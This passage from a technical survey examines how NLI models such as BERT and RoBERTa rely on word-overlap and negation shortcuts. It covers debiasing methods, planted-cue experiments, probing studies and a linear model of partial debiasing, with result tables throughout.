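| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
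|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The familiar bias towards entailment appears only in the top row. If even one word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise, BERT usually labels non-entailed pairs correctly. As overlap falls, the opposite bias appears, and both models increasingly label entailed pairs as non-entailed. The paper calls this the reverse word-overlap bias, and it acts like a heuristic that predicts non-entailment when the sentences share few words.

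Some of this gap probably comes from differences in how hard the pairs are. "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", but a model has to know that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors. Non-entailed pairs with few shared words are often easier because they describe unrelated events, such as a woman tending a garden and a woman cooking dinner. A model that ignored overlap could therefore still do worse on the entailed pairs. Both models also did better on entailed pairs with no shared words than on those with a few, which a rule based only on the amount of overlap would not predict. The table is good evidence that accuracy depends on overlap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the heuristic and how much from the difficulty of the inference.

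### Three debiasing methods at both ends

The same paper tested three ways of debiasing that don't require a researcher to name the heuristic. The simplest is to train for longer, which Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found helpful in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. Their BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Non-entailed pairs with at least 80% word overlap took more than 15 passes to reach a training loss near zero, much longer than the average pair. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levels off may therefore end training before the model has learned from these counterexamples.

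Another method uses a weak model to find hard training pairs. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) trained a model that represents each sentence by the average of its word vectors, ignoring word order. After each of five passes, they recorded which training pairs it labelled correctly. They call a pair forgettable if the model never labelled it correctly, or labelled it correctly and later got it wrong. In MNLI, 63,390 pairs (16%) were forgettable. They trained BERT for three passes on all of MNLI, then for three more on the forgettable pairs at a lower learning rate.

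The forgettable pairs reverse MNLI's usual pattern for two heuristics, word overlap and negation. In MNLI as a whole, the share of distinct words that occur in both sentences averages 33% for entailed pairs and 22% for the rest. Among the forgettable pairs, the figures are 26% and 30%. Words such as "not", "no" and "never" occur in 31.5% of MNLI's contradictory hypotheses and 10.4% of its other hypotheses. Among the forgettable pairs, they occur in 9.9% of contradictory hypotheses and 11.5% of the others.

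BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. Extra training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave a HANS accuracy of only 63.6%, so the choice of pairs mattered. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used HANS as their out-of-distribution test for MNLI, so this result doesn't show whether BERT also relied less on negation.

The remaining method is a product of experts whose bias-only model is TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT. It resembles self-debiasing, which *Looking at the Overlooked* did not test, except that the bias-only model is weak because it is small rather than because it was trained only briefly. The table gives HANS accuracy for all three methods, averaged over three runs.

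| Training | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (3 passes) | 98.5% | 29.3% | 98.5% | 48.2% |
| Long (20 passes) | 99.0% | 32.6% | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| Forgettable examples | 91.8% | 55.9% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 71.6% | 62.2% | 79.3% | 71.4% |

Forgettable examples and the product of experts greatly improved accuracy on the non-entailed pairs. Long training made no difference for RoBERTa, and BERT's gain of 3.3 points was smaller than the variation between runs. The product of experts also made BERT reject many more valid inferences, so its overall HANS accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 66.9%.

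On SNLI, all three methods did little to change the reverse heuristic. When the sentences shared few words, the debiased models performed much like the ordinary ones, although forgettable examples and the product of experts improved accuracy on non-entailed pairs with full overlap.

This result helps distinguish two ways a model can improve on HANS. A model that relies less on overlap should do better at both ends, accepting more entailed pairs with few shared words and rejecting more non-entailed pairs with many. A model that has only become more likely to answer "not entailed" would improve on the non-entailed half of HANS, but not on low-overlap entailments, where it might do worse. The losses on entailed HANS pairs suggest that such a shift explains at least part of the gains. The methods may also have failed on low-overlap entailments because reweighting cannot teach a model the vocabulary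 that some of those inferences require.

This problem would not have shown up on a broader test. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on WANLI, the collection of GPT-3-written pairs, from 56.9% to 71.6%, even though the reverse heuristic had not weakened.

### How much do rare counterexamples matter?

If a debiasing method works by drawing attention to counterexamples already in the training data, it should fail when there are none. Tu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by sorting MNLI's non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removing increasing numbers of them, starting with those with the most overlap. They counted only 727 of these pairs with full overlap, so in most of the removed pairs, the premise contained only some of the hypothesis's words.

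With about 6.4% of the training data removed, or roughly 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. RoBERTa-large, the biggest model with the most pretraining data, held up slightly better than the others. BERT without any pretraining scored 49.9% even when trained on the full dataset.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model generalize from a few counterexamples but doesn't let it extrapolate to patterns it has never seen. If so, a pretrained model is unlikely to resist a heuristic whose counterexamples are missing from its training data. But removing so many pairs both left the models with fewer counterexamples and made high overlap a more reliable sign of entailment, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

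The number of counterexamples needed also varies. The paraphrase dataset QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs whose questions contain exactly the same words, but pretraining barely helped on PAWS, where BERT-large scored 40.1%, about the same as the smaller BERT without pretraining. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with all 11,990 training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2 in HANS. Success on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn to avoid a heuristic whose exceptions are harder to recognise.

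*Looking at the Overlooked* appears to contradict Tu and colleagues. The paper removed several kinds of counterexample from the forgettable set before using it for the second stage of training. The table shows the effect on HANS.

| Removed from the forgettable set | Pairs removed | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 91.8% | 55.9% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
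| Non-entailed, full overlap | 782 | 93.2% | 50.3% | 92.1% | 66.1% |
| Non-entailed, at least 80% overlap | 6,350 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 95.9% | 60.8% |
| Entailed, at most 20% overlap | 1,801 | 91.9% | 55.4% | 89.8% | 68.7% |
| Entailed, no overlap | 482 | 92.1% | 55.5% | 88.6% | 69.5% |

The paper concludes that such counterexamples are not the main reason the method works. This seems right for BERT, which scored 29.3% on the non-entailed pairs without a second stage and kept about four-fifths of its improvement over that score with all 6,350 high-overlap counterexamples removed. RoBERTa kept only about three-fifths. Its overall HANS score fell only from 78.9% to 78.4%, because it labeled more of the entailed pairs correctly. The counterexamples had evidently made RoBERTa more likely to label both entailed and non-entailed pairs as non-entailment.

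Both models had already trained on all the counterexamples in the first stage, so the experiment does not show that a model can do without them. Tu and colleagues removed several times as many, and removed them from all of training. The two results are compatible if a model must train on counterexamples at some point but doesn't need the most extreme ones again in the second stage. The rest of the forgettable set could still weaken the heuristic, since its entailed pairs no longer have unusually high overlap. Removing the same counterexamples from both stages would show whether the first stage was responsible.

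*Looking at the Overlooked* also tried balancing the data from the start, fine-tuning BERT on small samples with equal numbers of examples at four levels of word overlap, from none to full. With the largest samples, BERT correctly rejected 15.8% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, compared with 0.1% for ordinary samples of the same size. Results varied widely between runs, and 15.8% is still very low, so balancing overlap was at best a partial remedy with so little data.

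### Later methods for unnamed or multiple heuristics

Researchers have mostly tested more recent methods on the same few challenge sets, including HANS. In *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, Korakakis and Vlachos (2023) adjust the weights of examples throughout training. In *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) apply a method similar to a product of experts to a model's attention, which determines how words influence one another. Honda and colleagues combine the predictions of several classifiers. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) aim to counter multiple heuristics by varying which parts of the input a model attends to.

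| Method | HANS, ordinary BERT | HANS, new method | Change on MNLI | Other heuristics tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax training | 62.6% | 72.8% | −0.8 | Cues in claims, shared words in paraphrases, a planted label, hypothesis cues in SNLI |
| Attention debiasing | 60.2% | 73.1% | −5.2 | Cues in claims, shared words in paraphrases |
| Mixture of experts | 55.2% | 67.2% | −3.4 | Cues in claims, shared words in paraphrases |
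| MiMu | 61.5% | 70.7% | −1.0 | Shared words in paraphrases; backgrounds, textures and watermarks in images |

FEVER-Symmetric tests whether a model relies on cues in claims when it decides whether evidence supports or refutes them. In the training data, claims with phrases such as "did not" tend to be refuted, much as MNLI hypotheses with negation tend to be contradictions. FEVER-Symmetric removes this correlation. It is a useful second test, but researchers train a separate model for it, so it can't show whether a model that avoids relying on overlap on HANS also avoids relying on negation. None of these tests isolates the reverse overlap heuristic.

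Minimax training uses a main model and a small auxiliary network with opposing goals:

min over θ, max over φ: Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(φ) *L*ᵢ(θ)

The main model, with parameters θ, has loss *L*ᵢ on example *i*, and the auxiliary network, with parameters φ, sets that example's weight *w*ᵢ. Training adjusts θ to lower the weighted loss and φ to raise it by giving more weight to examples with high losses. The weights can shift to other examples as the main model improves on some, whereas self-debiasing uses a fixed bias-only model. The main model first trains normally for three passes over the data, long enough to learn the heuristics, so that the examples where they fail have high losses.

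When Korakakis and Vlachos inverted the final ranking of weights, giving the lowest weights to the examples that had the highest, HANS accuracy fell to 59.6%. This supports their view that the weights identify useful examples. Their printed illustrations are less convincing. They list "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" as an easy entailment from MNLI, but the first sentence does not entail the second, and McCoy and colleagues used the same pair to show how the overlap heuristic fails.

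Minimax training also reduced the damage from a label planted at the start of the hypothesis. The gain was small for cues that occur naturally in hypotheses. When BERT was trained on SNLI, minimax training raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 81.8% on the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Korakakis and Vlachos note that the heuristics in all their datasets are well known and that the method still needs testing on others.

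Honda and colleagues' mixture of experts replaces BERT's output layer with several classifiers, called experts, and a router that sets each expert's weight in a prediction. During training, a penalty encourages the router to send different inputs to different experts, in the hope that they will rely on different features, but the method does not try to remove heuristics at this stage. At test time, a cautious rule replaces the router. It takes the lowest probability that any expert gives each label and chooses the label for which this minimum is highest.

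Suppose one expert gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and another gives 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. If the router relies mostly on the first expert, the answer is entailment. The cautious rule takes the lowest probability for each label, which gives 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05, and chooses the label with the highest of these, neutral. An expert that relies on word overlap can no longer decide the answer alone, but the rule helps only if at least one other expert relies on something else.

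With ten experts, accuracy on HANS was 59.4% using the router's own weights, 63.6% using equal weights and 67.2% using the cautious rule. Honda and colleagues chose all settings using ordinary development data, so they did not tune the method to HANS. However, the cautious rule had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across five runs, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.0%. On PAWS, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 55.7%, while accuracy on ordinary question pairs fell by 7.7 points.

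Zhao and colleagues designed MiMu to counter several heuristics in the same model. They first train a source model with an extra penalty for confident errors. A target model then learns from the source model's predictions while random masks hide some of the positions it could attend to. The masks are meant to keep the target model from relying on one small part of the input.

They tested this most directly on images. They added a different watermark to the training pictures of each class, so that both the watermark and the background could reveal the class, and then randomised one or both in the test pictures.

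| Randomised in the test pictures | Ordinary model | MiMu |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Watermark | 73.6% | 80.4% |
| Both | 74.2% | 78.7% |

MiMu improved accuracy in all three cases without using labels for either cue. This is better evidence than a single HANS score that MiMu reduces reliance on several heuristics, because the same training data contained both cues and the tests varied them separately.

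The text experiments did not include a comparable test. HANS and PAWS both concern shared words, and Zhao and colleagues report only an overall score for HANS, which could hide a loss on entailed pairs. Their PAWS results show a similar loss, with accuracy falling from 85.2% to 69.8% on true paraphrases while rising from 23.2% to 54.6% on non-paraphrases.

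## A planted second heuristic: when debiasing moves reliance elsewhere

The watermark experiment with MiMu put two cues in the same training pictures and tested the model on each separately. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, ran a similar experiment on text. They planted two cues in the training data and debiased BERT against only one of them. This sharply reduced BERT's reliance on that cue but usually increased its reliance on the other.

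### Six tasks with two planted cues

In each task, the model receives a pair of texts and chooses between two labels. Three tasks use lists of ten numbers, where associations from pretraining should matter less. The other three use NLI-style English sentences.

| Task | What determines the label | Targeted cue | Hidden cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether the first list starts with a larger number than the second | A "1" or a "2" in one of the lists | Whether the last or the second-to-last numbers of the two lists match |
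| Sum | Whether the first five numbers add up to more in the first list than in the second | Same | Same |
| Factorization | Whether the first five numbers of either list have a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | Same | Same |
| Lexical inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | "like" or "love" instead of "hate" | Whether both sentences start with the same phrase ("What we think" or "What we believe") |
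| Logical inference | Whether a statement with "and" and "or" follows from a list of people | "running" or "cycling" instead of "walking" | Whether both sentences end with the same phrase ("once more" or "once again") |
| Commonsense inference | Who a pronoun refers to | "Inside" or "Within" instead of "In" before "the story" | Whether both sentences start with the same phrase ("In the story being told" or "In the story being narrated") |

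In lexical inference, for example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails "What the group hate most is the illness". In the training data, "like" in place of "hate" indicates entailment, and "love" indicates non-entailment. Matching opening phrases also indicate entailment, and different ones indicate non-entailment. Each cue has a separate form for each label, because otherwise its absence could become a cue for the other label.

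The team tested example reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularization. They used the predictions of an ideal bias-only model, based only on the targeted cue, instead of training one. These predictions give both labels a probability of 0.5 whenever that cue is absent, so the debiasing methods received no information about the hidden cue.

Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance by counting how often the model chose the label a cue points to, on test pairs that contain the cue. In the test data, the cue is independent of the correct label, so it points to the wrong label on about half of these pairs. A model that always follows the cue scores 1, and a model that ignores it scores 0.5. Random guessing would also score 0.5, so that score doesn't mean the model can do the task.

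The score also sets a minimum for the damage a cue does. If *a* is the model's accuracy when the cue and the correct label agree, and *e* is its error rate when they conflict, then

reliance = (*a* + *e*)/2

Since *a* is at most 1, *e* is at least 2 × reliance − 1. A reliance of 0.9 therefore means the model gets at least 80% of the conflicting pairs wrong.

### Reliance before and after debiasing

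With ordinary training, BERT relied heavily on the targeted cue, scoring from 0.847 to 0.986. Reweighting and the product of experts lowered all six scores to between 0.47 and 0.51. Confidence regularization was less precise, with scores from 0.418 to 0.683. The first two methods succeeded almost perfectly by the usual standard, which tests only the targeted heuristic.

The table shows reliance on the hidden cue, averaged over five runs.

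| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

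Reliance rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons, including all 12 with reweighting or a product of experts. In lexical inference, the reweighted model followed the hidden cue on 99.9% of the pairs that contained it, so it got nearly every conflicting pair wrong.

All three exceptions came from confidence regularization. Reliance fell by only 0.01 in logical inference, by 0.04 in the sum task, and from 0.727 to 0.652 in commonsense inference. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that this method teaches the model to be uncertain, so on the hardest tasks it learns neither the hidden cue nor the task. Factorization is also among the hardest tasks but doesn't fit this explanation, because reliance there rose from 0.687 to 0.760.

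Among the tasks where every debiasing method increased reliance on the hidden cue, the increase was smallest for the greater-number task. BERT could do this task well, and even after debiasing its reliance on the hidden cue was at most 0.603. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a model relies more on the hidden cue when the task is harder. This fits the near-perfect reliance in factorization and commonsense inference, but difficulty can't be the only factor. In logical inference, the reweighted model scored 99.7% on pairs without cues, yet its reliance on the hidden cue was 0.904. It must have got at least 81% of the conflicting pairs wrong, compared with a minimum of 27% after ordinary training.

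The team also varied the training data for lexical inference, in which the cues pointed to the correct label 90% of the time. As they added wrong labels, the models debiased with reweighting or a product of experts relied more on the hidden cue, while the ordinary model relied more on the targeted one. Deleting every training pair with the targeted cue made the model rely on the hidden cue more than any other method did. This filtering prevents the model from learning the targeted cue, but it leaves a smaller dataset in which the hidden cue still predicts the label.

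Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three sentence tasks with a newer model, DeBERTa-large, and report that it behaved much like BERT. Their chart's axes are labeled with the targeted cue, but its caption refers to the hidden one, so the chart supports this claim less clearly than the table of BERT results does.

### Why removing a cue does not teach the task

The next table gives accuracy on pairs that contain neither cue. Guessing would score about 50%.

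| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 94.5% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| Sum | 83.0% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 76.8% |
| Factorization | 49.9% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Lexical inference | 67.6% | 67.1% | 70.1% | 66.6% |
| Logical inference | 100.0% | 99.7% | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| Commonsense inference | 50.2% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 49.8% |

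Debiasing rarely helped. The largest gain, 2.5 points in lexical inference, amounts to about 12 of the 476 test pairs. Confidence regularization lowered accuracy in every task except factorization, though only slightly in some.

A debiasing loss can reduce what the model gains from a cue, but it adds no information about how to solve the task. This is clearest in the factorization task. A rough estimate of the sums is usually enough for the sum task, but it is useless for factorization because adding 1 to any of the ten relevant numbers can change the answer. Similar examples therefore often have different labels. When BERT can't find the real rule in 5,000 factorization examples, the hidden cue is the only way left to lower the training loss on pairs where the targeted cue no longer helps.

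Ravichander and colleagues then removed the hidden cue from the training data, leaving the targeted cue as the only shortcut. Reweighting raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7% to 95.5%, so debiasing can help when the model is able to learn the task. Accuracy stayed at about 50% on factorization and reached at most 52.8% on commonsense inference. On some other learnable tasks, debiasing lowered accuracy, from 85.3% to 69.8% on sums with the product of experts and from 99.9% to 90.0% on logical inference with reweighting.

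They also estimated each task's difficulty by its minimum description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a model that learns from them in stages. When two labels are equally common, encoding the label for each pair takes one bit if the model has learned nothing, and less if it can predict the label. Factorization took 16,426 bits for 16,417 test pairs, or about one bit per pair, so the model had learned nothing useful. The greater-number task took only 3,877 bits for a similar number of pairs.

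The team used 476 pairs for each sentence task. Commonsense inference took 480 bits and logical inference took 477, yet BERT solved logical inference almost perfectly after training on 20,000 pairs. The measure therefore shows how hard a task is to learn from a few hundred examples, not whether BERT can learn it with more. BERT's failure on commonsense inference may also come from a lack of data, since that task had only 2,080 training pairs.

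### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Writing "What we think" instead of "What we believe" has almost no effect on whether "sickness" and "illness" are synonyms, but many natural cues do affect the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this difference with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature changes the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question.

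An irrelevant feature, such as a director's name in a film review, has low necessity and low sufficiency. Negation has high necessity but low sufficiency. "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis won't reliably create a contradiction. Word overlap is similar, since replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually breaks an entailment. Joshi and colleagues consider negation and word overlap spurious because neither is sufficient by itself.

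This difference makes reliance much easier to measure for planted cues. Ravichander and colleagues could vary their cues without changing the correct label, so any resulting change in the model's predictions was a mistake. Varying a natural cue such as negation, however, should often change the predictions. Researchers therefore have to find pairs with the same cue and different labels, and these pairs may be harder for other reasons.

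Joshi and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on which high-overlap pairs are used for testing. BERT trained on MNLI scored 12.9% on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 82.5% on non-entailed MNLI pairs in which the premise contained more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. For RoBERTa-large, the scores were 56.2% and 93.6%. They attribute the gap to constructions in HANS that are rare in MNLI. Full word overlap, which every HANS pair has, probably contributed too, since on non-entailed SNLI pairs BERT also failed mostly when the overlap was full.

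A planted cue may also be easier to remove than a natural one. In the 2022 talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, He He compared word overlap with an artificial cue, "!!" at the end of neutral hypotheses. RoBERTa-large was trained only on examples that contained "!!", balanced so that the cue no longer predicted the label. It then did about equally well on new examples with and without the cue. With word overlap, its accuracy still differed between high- and low-overlap pairs, because low-overlap pairs require knowledge that the model doesn't learn from high-overlap pairs.

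The large shifts in the six tasks therefore suggest that debiasing can move reliance to another cue, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so in ordinary NLI data. In the MNLI experiments of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues and of Liu, Zheng and colleagues, debiasing against word overlap changed accuracy by less than 4 points on pairs where hypothesis cues fail to predict the label. The controlled datasets contain only two cues, while MNLI has many. If debiasing spreads a model's reliance over several of them, a test of any single cue might detect little change.

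Debiasing has similar side effects on social biases in more recent language models. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four mitigation techniques on ten models for racial, religious, gender and profession-related stereotypes. Reducing one kind of bias often made another worse or made the model's output less coherent. These biases aren't inference heuristics, but the result suggests that the side effects aren't limited to BERT or planted cues.

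### Edited data that strengthens natural cues

Natural cues can become stronger, as happened with counterfactually edited training data. Crowdworkers edited about 1,700 SNLI pairs, changing each as little as possible to make a different label correct. The original and edited pairs share most of their words but have different labels, so the shared words should no longer predict the label. In principle, this could weaken cues that nobody has identified.

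He's talk uses film and book reviews to show how this works and how it can fail. Suppose the original data are "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). A word-counting model would treat "book" as a positive word and "movie" as a negative one. The edited versions are "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive). With these added, "book" and "movie" each occur once with each label, so the model gives them no weight. But "good" also occurs once with each label, so it gets no weight either, and "not" becomes a sign of a negative review.

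Something similar happened in the edited SNLI data. Of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 52% were contradictions before editing and 66% after. Of the pairs whose premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, 66% were entailments before editing and 77% after. The workers had to change the label, but they didn't have to balance either cue.

In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He tested whether models picked up the stronger negation cue. They compared models trained on edited data with models trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. On MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data. On the test that adds "and false is not true" to hypotheses, accuracy was 49.6% and 57.5%, respectively. Both kinds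 of model scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS, so that test couldn't show whether the stronger overlap cue had lowered accuracy.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* reports the same problem on the added-phrase test. RoBERTa did worse there when trained on all 8,300 original and edited pairs than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the extra data had made it more vulnerable to this cue. The edited data was also less varied, with only about 70% as many distinct four-word phrases as the same amount of ordinary SNLI data.

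Joshi and He also withheld whole types of edit from training. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time, and tested it on each type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: phrases replaced | Test: number words changed | Test: negation changed | Test: words deleted |
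|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on replaced or inserted words improved accuracy on the same type of edit but lowered it on most others. The largest drop was on negation, where training on insertions reduced accuracy from 69.3% to 55.0%. Phrase replacement transferred better, probably because it is a broad category that includes many smaller changes. This experiment tests whether a model detects meaningful differences that the training edits didn't cover, rather than whether it avoids a hidden heuristic. But the two are connected, because a model that stops detecting a meaningful difference has fewer valid ways to choose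 the label.

Mixing more types of edit, with the total amount of data held constant, improved accuracy on MNLI. But RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on the full mixture, compared with 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data.

### What a debiased model still represents

Researchers can also look for a heuristic inside the model by using a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property of the input from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which its final layer chooses a label. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained linear probes to detect whether a sentence pair contained a known cue. For word overlap, the cue was present if the premise contained all of the hypothesis's words.

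They scored each probe by compression, which is based on the same description length as the difficulty measure above:

compression = bits needed when guessing / bits needed with the probe

A compression of 1 means the representation doesn't help the probe detect the cue, and higher values mean the probe can detect it more easily. The table shows results for word overlap in BERT models trained on MNLI. The last column gives the models' own accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS.

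| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap bias-only model | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap bias-only model | 4.0 | 92.6% | 67.4% |
| Confidence regularization, briefly trained bias-only model | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT bias-only model | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

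Fine-tuning made overlap easier to detect, and debiasing made it easier still, even though the debiased models made fewer of the errors that the heuristic predicts. Strengthening the debiasing by raising the focal loss's γ from 1 to 4 also raised compression. Exceptions include two debiasing methods that, on SNLI, improved accuracy on HANS but lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.1 or 4.2.

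Mendelson and Belinkov also calculated the correlation between compression and robustness across models for seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, and the one for negation on MNLI was −0.26. Each used only six to eight models, so the individual values are uncertain.

A probe can show that a representation contains information about a cue, but not that the model uses it to choose a label. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training older NLI models only on MNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense couldn't help these models choose a label, yet probes of one recurrent network detected it with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell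 to about 61% when the network started with random ones.

A model may need to represent overlap to avoid the heuristic. When two sentences share all their words, word order and grammar matter more, so recognising the overlap could help the model judge them correctly. This would explain how debiased BERT could encode overlap more clearly and still do better on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov also say the extra information isn't necessarily harmful.

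*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a more direct test, which removes a property from the representation and checks whether the model's predictions change. Joshi and colleagues used this method and found that removing overlap significantly reduced NLI accuracy, while removing a planted punctuation cue did not. This fits the idea that the model needs overlap as part of a larger judgement.

But removal can also damage information unrelated to the cue. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe for the cue can rely partly on features for the main task, even when the cue's own features would give it perfect accuracy. Removing everything the probe uses then removes some of those task features too. In their experiments, which included negation in MNLI, this could lower accuracy even for a model that had never used the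 cue. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore does not prove that the model relied on the cue either. Changing a planted cue in the input avoids this problem because the rest of the text and the correct label stay the same.

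## A mathematical model of partial coverage

Alavi uses a simple linear model to explain when debiasing against one heuristic increases reliance on another, as it usually did with the planted cues. The model has one core feature and several heuristics, and training neutralises only some of the heuristics. This can be enough for the model to resist the rest, but it can also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

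### The margin rule

Each example has one of two equally common labels. Each feature, whether the core feature or a heuristic, points to one of the two. A feature's reliability is the share of training examples in which it points to the correct label. Among examples with the same label, whether one feature points to the correct label is independent of whether another does.

A feature with a reliability of 80% is four times as likely to point to a label when that label is correct as when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, it therefore multiplies the odds of that label by 4. Independent features each multiply the odds by their own factor, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Each feature then adds or subtracts its log-odds:

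*s* = ln(reliability / (1 − reliability))

Alavi proves that logistic regression, a linear classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss, learns exactly these values from unlimited data. Neutralising a heuristic means giving it a random value in every training example and leaving the rest of the example unchanged. The heuristic's reliability then drops to 50% and its log-odds to 0, so it no longer affects the decision. The log-odds of the other features stay the same.

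For a test example on which the core feature is right, the margin is

*M* = *s* of the core + total *s* of the remaining heuristics that are right − total *s* of the remaining heuristics that are wrong

The model chooses the correct label if *M* is above 0. The margin is lowest when all the remaining heuristics mislead, so the model resists every combination of them exactly when

*s* of the core > total *s* of all remaining heuristics

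Researchers therefore don't have to neutralise every heuristic, and they can meet the condition in the fewest steps by starting with the most reliable ones. But several weak heuristics can add up to a strong one. If one heuristic with a reliability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) remains, the core's reliability must be above 80%. If three such heuristics remain, their combined odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, and the core's reliability must be above 98.5%.

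Neutralising heuristic *j* also lowers the margin by *s*ⱼ on every example where that heuristic was right. Such an example goes from right to wrong exactly when

0 < *M* ≤ *s*ⱼ

Debiasing against heuristic *j* can lower accuracy on a particular group of examples if *j* had been compensating there for another heuristic that misleads. The lowest margin still rises, because in the worst case *j* was misleading too.

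### Neutralising overlap but not negation

Based on the MNLI counts, lexical overlap has a reliability of 0.892 (log-odds 2.11). Suppose a negation cue has a reliability of 0.80 (log-odds 1.39) and debiasing neutralises only overlap. The table gives the margins for two values of the core's reliability, 0.85 (log-odds 1.73) and 0.78 (log-odds 1.27).

| Heuristics that mislead | Core 0.85, before | Core 0.85, after | Core 0.78, before | Core 0.78, after |
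|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.23 | 3.12 | 4.76 | 2.65 |
| Overlap only | 1.01 | 3.12 | 0.54 | 2.65 |
| Negation only | 2.46 | 0.35 | 1.99 | −0.12 |
| Both | −1.76 | 0.35 | −2.23 | −0.12 |

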